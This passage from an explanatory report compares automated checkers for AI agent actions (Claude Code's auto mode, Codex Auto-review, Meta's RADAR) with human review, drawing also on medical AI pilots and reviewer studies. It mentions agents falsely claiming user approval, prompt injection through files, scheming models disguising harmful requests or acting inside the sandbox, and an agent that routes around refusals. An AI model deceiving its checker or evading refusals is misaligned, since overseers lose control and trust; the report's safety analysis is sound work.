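At launch, the classifier had more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion, disabling security logs, and sending internal data to outside services. A company can add rules and list the repositories and services it trusts. A developer can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will then block attempts to send code changes to the shared server. Anthropic warns that this limit can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation to save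 space, so a fixed rule that denies the action is more dependable.

### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, the commands the agent proposes to run. According to Anthropic, Claude Code removes everything the agent writes about those commands, because the agent might justify them persuasively but falsely, for example by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion.

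Claude Code also withholds the results of tool calls, such as the contents of files and web pages, from its classifier as a defence against prompt injection. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a website, the classifier doesn't read that instruction. It receives only the agent's command to send passwords to an outside address, which the user didn't request. A separate filter scans tool results before they reach the agent and adds a warning if something looks like a prompt injection.

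The drawback is that the classifier's input doesn't always show where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the input doesn't show whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation after testing alternatives. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier perform worse on overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

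This design suits coding because a dangerous command often looks dangerous by itself. It would suit the kitchenware retailer less well, because a $60 refund looks the same whether or not the blender is broken. A checker that never opened attachments could not be fooled by a hidden note saying that head office had approved the refund, but it also couldn't compare the customer's photo with the claim.

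### When auto mode returns to a person

Claude Code normally handles a blocked action without asking the user. It tells the agent that the classifier blocked the action and instructs it to find a safer approach without working around the block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks.

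This backstop brings in a person when the classifier repeatedly blocks the agent's proposed actions, whatever the stakes. If the classifier wrongly allows a disastrous command, the count of blocked actions doesn't rise and nobody receives a prompt.

The backstop has also become weaker for unattended runs. In March, Anthropic said that Claude Code would end such a run when it reached the limit. By September, Anthropic said that the blocked action wouldn't run but the agent would keep working. A company that leaves agents running overnight therefore can't rely on the limit as an emergency stop.

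Agents that delegate work need extra checks. When one agent gives a task to another, the second agent receives it as if it came from the user, so everything in it looks authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with the user's request. It also reviews the second agent's actions as they happen and again at the end, and adds a warning to the results if it finds a problem.

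### How Codex's Auto-review works

Auto-review builds on Codex's sandbox. By default, Codex can read files, and it can edit files and run commands in designated folders, but it has no network access. It needs no approval within those limits. To reach a website or change a file elsewhere, it must ask for approval, and in manual mode the request goes to the user.

With Auto-review on, the request goes to a second AI agent. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox and its limits stay the same. Some requests still go directly to the user, including requests to control other applications on the computer.

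One reason to separate the two roles, according to Trębacz and colleagues, is that OpenAI optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. It considers the user's request, the company's security policy and the action's likely effect, and it can approve a risky action that the user has explicitly requested.

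The reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. It sees the user's messages, the agent's visible progress updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything, so it could check where job "abc123" came from. However, it is also exposed to text written by the agent or an attacker. Anthropic found that extra material made its own classifier worse, but that finding may not apply to Codex, which uses a different model and policy.

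If the reviewer denies a request, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a materially safer way or ask the user. Codex interrupts the work after three consecutive denials, or after ten denials within the last fifty reviews. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again if company policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

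### What happened to 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Asked to leave the sandbox, and the reviewer approved | 713 |
| Asked to leave the sandbox, the reviewer denied the request, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Asked to leave the sandbox, the reviewer denied the request, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |
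| Total | 10,000 |

In manual mode, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have interrupted someone, taking two hours at ten seconds each. With Auto-review, the user had three questions to answer, one for every 240 requests. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often.

The snapshot measures interruptions, not whether the decisions were right. The automated reviewer denied 7 of the 720 requests. If 10 had been dangerous, it would have missed at least three, but the counts don't show how many were dangerous. It approved 99 percent of requests, compared with 97 percent for Claude Code's users, so if a high approval rate proved that a reviewer wasn't paying attention, that would apply to the automated reviewer too.

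Most of the reduction in review comes from the sandbox, which let 93 percent of the actions run without any review. That is reasonable if the sandbox is tightly restricted. If a company gave its sandbox open access to the internet, fewer requests would reach the reviewer and there would be fewer interruptions, but the company would be less protected. OpenAI advises companies to widen the sandbox only for specific folders and commands that they use often.

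Cursor reports a similar pattern. Gomes and McPeak say Cursor's checker blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and that about 7 percent of chats include at least one interruption. As with Codex, a blocked agent can often find another way without involving the user.

### From an option to the default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on Claude's Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Users who had already chosen another default could keep it. Anthropic also stopped charging customers on these plans for the extra computing that the classifier uses.

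Companies on the Enterprise plan, and those that use Claude through its API or a cloud provider, still had to opt in. Anthropic said in August that it planned to change this within about a month, but in late September the documentation still listed manual mode as their default. In an update on 22 October, Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before the switch.

By early December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* no longer distinguished between plans. It describes auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, from version 2.1.283 of the software. In the blog post *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, independent developer Ganglani (2026) interprets this as covering every plan and complains that Anthropic made the change quietly. An employee on an Enterprise plan with up-to-date software will therefore probably start in auto mode unless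 the company has chosen another mode.

Administrators can make manual mode the default, but employees can still switch to auto mode unless the administrator disables it for the organisation. Since 6 November, if a company has turned off the usage data that Claude Code sends to Anthropic, the software may ask the user about actions that Anthropic's servers can't check, or deny them, according to Anthropic. This change doesn't apply to customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

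OpenAI's documentation describes Auto-review as a setting that users or administrators turn on. By the end of April, it already accounted for most of the Codex desktop app's usage within OpenAI, measured by text processed. Cursor has made its own version the default for new users.

Automated approval appeals to businesses because it lets Claude work longer without interruption. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, Vorwerck (2026) says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25 percent more code changes. However, early adopters may have been more productive anyway, and the number of changes is weak evidence of their quality.

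### Where the makers still want a person

Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, themselves. Its documentation says auto mode "does not guarantee safety". In March, Anthropic said auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping every check, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approved each action. Its reason was that auto mode's classifier had missed 17 percent of a small set of real overeager actions.

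Trębacz and colleagues likewise say that no one should treat Auto-review as a guarantee of security. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The authors also say that it doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. They recommend additional monitoring, including of the model's reasoning.

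OpenAI (2026) describes the controls it uses alongside the reviewer when its own staff use Codex. Employees can't override the settings that require Codex to stay in a sandbox. Codex can visit approved websites but needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and fixed rules can block dangerous commands. The company also logs what the agent does. When security software raises an alert, another AI tool examines those logs and passes its analysis to the security team. People remain involved, but mostly in setting limits and investigating afterwards.

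Some of Anthropic's showcase customers also make exceptions. Vorwerck interviewed Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the business software company Gusto, who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when Claude is working on production infrastructure. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, Evan Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so their examples don't show how common such exceptions are. But even these enthusiastic users keep some decisions for themselves, based on who would be affected and how bad a mistake could be.

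## The case for sending only risky cases to people

Users like these decide for themselves when to switch off the automated checker. In the mixed design, a company decides this in advance. It automates low-risk, reversible actions, leaves the rest to people, and automates more only after a record of safe results.

### Why a company might sort cases by risk

The larger retailer's supervisors would need 100 working hours a day to review every refund at two minutes each. Suppose the retailer can tell that 2,700 of its 3,000 daily refunds are small, match the order record and come from customers with no history of disputes. If software approves those, supervisors can spend ten minutes on each of the other 300, for a total of 50 hours.

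Sending only risky cases to people works only if the company can tell in advance where most of the harm will occur. If wrong refunds were equally common among the 300 cases sent to people and the 2,700 left to software, the software would approve 90 percent of the wrong refunds.

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, applies the same reasoning to whole agents. It says companies often control simple agents too strictly, which slows work and pushes staff to build their own tools without approval, and control autonomous agents too loosely, which increases security and compliance risks. Gartner recommends four levels of autonomy: reading data, giving advice, acting after a person approves each action, and acting independently within limits. Agents at the highest level need the strictest controls, including an automatic shutoff and a fast way to undo actions.

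Gartner also predicts that 40 percent of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they discover only after something goes wrong. This prediction is weak evidence because Gartner sells advice on the subject and doesn't explain how it reached the figure.

### How Meta's RADAR chooses who reviews a change

Meta sorts individual actions instead of whole agents. Its engineers normally review one another's code before it joins the shared codebase. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that AI tools have overwhelmed this process. In one year, the amount of code in each change a person added to the codebase roughly doubled, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51 percent, mostly because of AI agents. Reviewers handled a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had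 thousands waiting.

RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, lands some changes without a human review and sends the rest to people. It begins with the source of each change:

| Source | What Meta checks about the source | What RADAR checks in each change | Usual risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that makes a fully specified edit, such as a mechanical reorganisation | Engineers approve the edit once | Standard exclusions only | None |
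| AI-generated bulk edits | Engineers review the setup | Risk score and AI reviewer | Safest 20 percent |
| RACER, an AI tool for routine code maintenance | Each set of instructions needs a good safety record | Risk score and AI reviewer | Safest 20 percent, or 50 percent for trusted instructions |
| A person | Job role, experience and on-call arrangements | Content rules, risk score and AI reviewer | Safest 5 percent |

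Changes written by people face the strictest threshold, probably because RACER repeats the same kind of edit many times, which gives Meta a record to judge it by, whereas an engineer's next change could be almost anything.

The risk score comes from a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in Meta's live products. RADAR compares scores by percentile, so a P5 threshold admits only the 5 percent of changes with the lowest scores, and P50 admits the lower half. If Meta ranked 1,000 changes from safest to riskiest, number 150 would pass at P20 and P50 but fail at P5. Because percentiles are relative, half of the changes would still pass at P50 if every change became riskier and Meta recalculated the ranking.

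Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds. One has effectively switched off the score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

That reviewer is a language model that reads the code and sorts every edit into categories. Safe categories include formatting, documentation, extra tests and the removal of unused code. Risk signals include bugs, security vulnerabilities and major restructuring. The reviewer approves a change only if all its edits fall into safe categories and its confidence score is at least 8 out of 10. Any risk signal sends the change to a person. This step can catch a logic error in a small change that rules based on file names and other metadata would miss. However, Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes with a confidence score of 8 or more prove safe.

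### Track records, caps and exclusions

RACER works from runbooks, which are preset instructions for one kind of edit. RADAR lands a runbook's changes only if the runbook has caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days, has a minimum number of landed changes, and has low rates of reverts (changes that engineers later undid) and of rejections by human reviewers. RADAR may therefore land one runbook's edits but not identical edits from another runbook whose changes engineers have often undone.

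Each runbook has a daily cap of 10 to 2,000 changes, depending on its record, which limits how many bad changes it can land if it goes wrong. Meta keeps a denylist of runbooks that have caused incidents or affect sensitive areas, and RADAR never lands their changes. RADAR also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that people review changes to tests.

Some code always goes to people, whatever its score. This includes open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on financial reporting, and code that already requires additional reviews.

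An automated change waits for a set period after approval, during which a person can reject it, so a human is on the loop. For a change written by a person, RADAR has two levels of approval. At the first, the author can land the change immediately and a colleague reviews it later. The second has stricter criteria and waives the later review. The author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer.

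### What RADAR's safety record shows

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, about 25,000 a day at its peak, and landed 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed have one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the incident rate. These results show that a large company can run such a system at scale without an obvious rise in failures.

They do not show that automated review is safer than human review, because RADAR handles changes that Meta has already judged least risky. Sorting alone can produce a large difference. As an example of how the risk score can perform, Adams and colleagues describe flagging 10 percent of changes and catching 60 percent of those that cause incidents. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 changes cause an incident and that every change gets exactly the same review:

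| | Changes | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6 percent |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 40 | 0.04 percent |

The unflagged changes had about one fourteenth the incident rate of the flagged ones, even though both received the same quality of review. RADAR often uses a stricter threshold than this and also uses exclusions and track records, which could widen the difference.

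The published ratios also cover every change RADAR reviewed, including those it passed to people, so they don't isolate the changes that landed without human review.

A fairer test would send a random half of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues did not do this, and they acknowledge that differences between the groups could explain some of the results. According to a footnote, experts examined every incident and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which probably means they thought a reviewer would have missed them too. The paper doesn't describe how the experts decided this.

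Reverts and incidents are also imperfect measures of harm. Engineers sometimes fix a fault without declaring an incident, or undo a harmless change as a precaution. When several changes land close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused a failure.

### The "330%" reduction and the wider threshold

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%" compared with human-reviewed changes. A time can't fall by more than 100 percent, and the paper doesn't define the figure. It may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330 percent longer (4.3 times as long), which would be a reduction of about 77 percent, or that they took 3.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of about 70 percent.

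The paper also reports a 35 percent fall in the median time that changes spend waiting for and undergoing review, which is easier to interpret. But simple changes would probably close faster even without RADAR, so neither comparison shows how much time RADAR saves.

During the rollout, Meta relaxed a risk threshold from P25 to P50. The approval rate afterwards was 60 percent, but the paper doesn't give the earlier rate, so the size of the increase is unknown. It reports safety ratios for all 535,000 changes together, not separately for those made before and after the threshold moved. Meta may also have altered other rules at the same time. The paper concludes that the wider threshold did not reduce safety, but establishing that would require separate figures for the newly eligible changes, because a rise in incidents among them might not show up in an average that includes many safer changes.

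Other companies may not get the same results, because Meta has extensive automated tests, releases changes in stages and can reverse them quickly. Code review also spreads knowledge among engineers, and some of that is lost when changes skip it. Adams and colleagues think the time saved is currently worth the loss, but they warn that this could change as RADAR handles more work.

### A randomised trial in Swedish breast screening

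Better evidence for sorting cases by risk comes from medicine. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that compared this practice with a system in which an AI score helped decide how many radiologists were needed.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to the two systems between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, the software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study. The radiologists also used the software as decision support.

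| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Catch rate | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
| False alarm rate | 1.5 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, which also reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. Each scan therefore received a little over one reading on average, instead of two. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, gives the catch rates and reports a larger gain for women with extremely dense breasts, from 60 to 71 percent. The bottom row, from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), is the trial's main outcome.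 Interval cancers were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial showed that the new system was no worse than the old one, which is what it was designed to test.

Because researchers assigned women at random, the two groups should have had similar risks at the start, unlike the groups in the comparison at Meta. But the trial tested a milder form of automation. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the result supports varying the amount of human review, not removing it. The trial also can't separate the benefit of sorting the scans from that of the decision support.

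### How physician review declines in Utah's acne pilot

Utah is testing a design in which human review becomes lighter over time. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne treatments. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

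| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Every prescription, before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Every prescription, after the system has issued it |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample of prescriptions, after the system has issued them |

Accounts of the review schedule differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews of a sample in the third. The company, quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), says physicians review second-stage cases at least weekly. In the third stage, it says, they check 10 percent of prescriptions each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. The company also says that two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage.

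Nolla must treat enough patients and meet several other conditions before it can move to the next stage. The company says that physicians must agree with at least 95 percent of the AI's prescriptions, that no patient may suffer a serious adverse event, and that the state must approve the move in writing. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

Throughout the pilot, patients can message a physician. Those who don't improve, or who need more than a topical treatment, go to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The company sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes.

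The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company, Nolla, from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm the AI causes. The state does not endorse the technology, and the agreement relaxes only state rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system counts as a medical device that needs federal approval.

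### How much evidence a safety record provides

Utah's other prescribing pilots set different targets. Legion, which renews existing prescriptions, needs more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 cases and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Under the department's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies may propose their own benchmarks, but the state's AI office and the relevant licensing agency must approve them.

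The way a company counts agreement can determine whether it meets its target. Doctronic runs a similar pilot for renewals of 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first physician agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew. When that physician asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two agreed in 97 percent of cases. If Doctronic had to meet a 95 percent target, it would fail by the first count and pass by the second. The second count could not be lower than the first, because it added cases in which only the second physician agreed.

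Physicians also reviewed cases that the AI had declined to renew, and considered 31 percent of those decisions too cautious. The company said it could adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would reduce false alarms, but the existing agreement rate was measured on the more cautious version.

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for Doctronic's pilot to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the company would have to demonstrate consistent safety before that changed. The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began.

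When harm is rare, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If none of Nolla's first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent. After 600 patients without one, the upper limit falls to about 0.5 percent. That may be low enough for an acne cream, but not for a drug that occasionally causes fatal reactions. By the same arithmetic, a RACER runbook that has landed 300 changes without an incident could still cause one about once in every 100 changes.

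Evidence can accumulate slowly, as the Swedish trial shows. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that after the trial had included 80,033 women, the AI group's higher detection rate was not yet statistically significant, and researchers could conclude only that detection had not declined.

A record also applies only to the kind of action that produced it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a defined class of action, without counting evidence from other classes, and always requiring approval for some actions. At the kitchenware retailer, a year of accurate $60 refunds might justify raising the automatic limit to $100, but it wouldn't justify letting the agent close customers' accounts. Nolla is exploring birth control prescriptions, where its results with acne would count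 for little under this rule.

### What happens when the risk score is wrong

The main objection to the mixed design is that people don't review the cases the score marks as safe, so if the score is wrong about one of them, no reviewer has the chance to notice.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* measured this kind of error in 13,896 past mammograms, selected to include 1,254 cancers. Radiologists had found 949 of the cancers at screening, and the AI gave 880 of those its top score of 10 and the other 69 lower scores. For 21 of the 69, only one of the two radiologists had flagged the scan for discussion. Under the Swedish rule, only one radiologist would have read each of those 21 scans, and it might have been the one who saw nothing wrong.

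About 22 percent of the scans received the lowest score, 1. If software alone had cleared them, screening would have missed 3 of the 949 cancers that radiologists found. Another 23 cancers with a score of 1 were found only between screenings, so the radiologists hadn't caught them either. A risk score can't determine whether reading about a fifth fewer scans justifies missing three cancers.

A score can also change without anyone intending to change the rules. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the same software. The older one gave the top score to 87.1 percent of cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5 percent. Both gave it to only about 45 percent of cancers that appeared between screenings. A hospital that installed the update would therefore send different women to a second radiologist. *Diagnostic accuracy,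 fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, the live data differed from the data they had used before, and they needed to reset the threshold.

In a business, people may also learn to exploit the score. If the retailer automatically approves refunds below $100 for customers without disputes, a fraudster can open new accounts and claim a $95 refund on each.

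Defenders of the mixed design can reply that a company doesn't have to rely on the score alone. At Meta, a change with a low risk score usually still has to pass an AI review, and the exclusions apply whatever the score. Multiple checks help most if they fail in different ways. A subtle bug in familiar-looking code could get past both the risk model and the AI reviewer. The organisation that switched off its score for automated changes also has one fewer check.

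A company can also check a random sample of the cases it considers safe, because reviewing only complaints and escalations would miss errors that nobody recognised. A 10 percent sample has a 10 percent chance of including a mistake that affects one patient, but about a 96 percent chance of including at least one instance of a mistake that affects 30. Sampling is therefore much better at finding repeated faults than isolated ones, but it finds them after the patients have received their prescriptions. For this reason, the mixed design limits automation to actions that a company can reverse or whose harm it can tolerate.

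Finally, defenders can point out that a company with too many cases already rations human attention. Meta had thousands of changes waiting for review before it automated the review of the safest ones. Without a risk score, a reviewer under pressure may hurry through a dangerous change as quickly as a harmless one. If a company stops sending safer cases to reviewers, the protection it loses depends on how many errors reviewers would have caught in those cases.

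## When human reviewers catch errors and when they miss them

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how many errors reviewers of its coding agent catch. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

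The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's checker stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent. Anthropic reports that the checker alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Checker stopped it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
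| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the checker could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent. Adding a person to the checker would therefore raise the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points, and someone would have to answer every prompt.

The commands that the checker missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. The testers stopped about 15 percent of the commands that the checker also stopped, but only 5 percent of those it allowed. If the testers had done equally well on both groups, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the checker, instead of 6.

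The testers' catch rate also fell during long sessions, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the most likely explanation, although the testers who reached the fiftieth prompt may also have been the ones who clicked through quickly. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because even early in a session the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Giving reviewers frequent breaks might prevent the decline, but their catch rate would still be low.

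### How far the testers' result applies

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Developers whose own work is at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, though they didn't know what the evaluation measured.

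Anthropic sells the checker and ran the study. It doesn't report how often the testers or the checker raised false alarms on harmless commands in the same sessions. This rate matters because a checker that blocked every command would catch 100 percent of the dangerous ones. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode would still have allowed 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

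The study had 1,053 testers, so the margin of error for the human catch rate is only about two percentage points either way. It is therefore good evidence that people miss most of the dangerous commands that appear among many routine technical prompts, but much weaker evidence of what a particular company's staff would catch.

### A study in which people stopped more

People did much better in an experiment on everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 US adults from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

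Thirty-four participants had to approve or deny every action. They blocked about 60 percent of the unrequested actions and allowed 94 percent of the necessary ones.

Several differences could explain why Yan's participants stopped so much more than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, while a shell command can be hard even for a programmer to interpret. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants regularly encountered something to refuse. The session was also short, about 11 minutes including the questionnaires. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

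The two studies also measured different things. Users may welcome an action they didn't request. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling.

Yan had another group of 35 people write rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. For each kind they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. They approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40 percent in the group that reviewed everything. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked fewer unrequested actions overall.

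Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't establish that. People in the rules group saw only the actions their own rules sent back, and Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment. The overall difference in blocking was similar among the participants Yan assigned at random. Participants in every group reported a strong sense of control, so a company can't judge its oversight by asking reviewers whether they feel in charge.

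### Plans, prompts and interruptions

Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of single prompts, perhaps because a plan gives them more to judge. A plan describes the whole task before work starts, so users can compare it with what they wanted. A prompt to run one command comes mid-task and shows little about how the command fits in.

Neither figure measures how often reviewers catch errors, because nobody has established how many of those prompts and plans deserved rejection. Even a careful reading of the plan misses some risks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, distinguishes reviewing an agent's code from approving its actions, because an action's effects may never appear in the code. For example, an agent could fix a bug correctly but also upload an access token to an outside server, and a developer who checked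 only the finished code would miss the upload.

Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching and intervening. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of how people use its agents. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over the same range of experience, the share of work steps that users interrupted rose from about 5 percent to 9 percent.

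Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users give the agent more freedom and step in when something goes wrong, in effect moving from a human-in-the-loop design to a human-on-the-loop one. However, many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users made 32 percent of them to provide missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 percent because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had all the help they needed.

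Users also need time to react before they can interrupt an agent. The median work step lasted about 45 seconds, and a single command within a step can delete a folder almost instantly. A user who watches closely may stop an agent that drifts off course over half an hour, but probably won't stop one bad command.

### How developers oversee agents

Interviews suggest that many developers don't watch coding agents closely. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the results afterwards, but most rarely monitored it while it ran. They usually gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, so watching seemed unnecessary.

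Reviewers who did notice trouble during a run often relied on indirect signs, such as an agent taking unusually long. Correcting the agent midway was unreliable. One developer said that giving the agent better information didn't get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Reviewing the finished work was also difficult because developers found the agent's code harder to follow than their own, and there was a lot of it. If they asked for a correction, they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. Mitchell and colleagues' point about reviewers trusting plans and test results draws on the same interviews, and the two papers share an author. The developers also skimmed summaries for anything odd and tended to trust the agent when they were working with unfamiliar technology. One had released a feature written in Go,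 a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

That last habit is a problem for any company that relies on human approval, because reviewers defer to the agent when they are least able to spot its mistakes. Some developers gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident if the answers agreed. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but both agents can make the same mistake.

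Some people reviewed carefully. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on them to know how it worked. The same people often relaxed their checks for prototypes that nobody else would use.

A larger study found similar variation. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission prompts. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

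| What respondents said about permission prompts | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 48 percent |
| They skim requests | 34 percent |
| They approve by default | 21 percent |
| They have become less careful over time | 34 percent |
| They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 77 percent |
| They look harder at unexpected requests | 64 percent |

If these answers are accurate, many developers already sort requests by risk, and they may catch more of the dangerous ones than their overall approval rate suggests. But people often overestimate their own diligence, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Deadlines also affect how carefully people review. One developer told the researchers that with three hours left to deliver something, they would not read anything and would just test whether the result worked.

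An agent may keep pursuing the same aim after a reviewer catches a bad request. When another developer refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on in a different way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are rejecting one command or a whole approach.

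### Reviewing without the decisive evidence

Gaube and colleagues explain that a reviewer can fail because the information needed to spot a problem is unavailable, or because the reviewer overlooks or misinterprets the information. Recent studies of agents provide examples of each.

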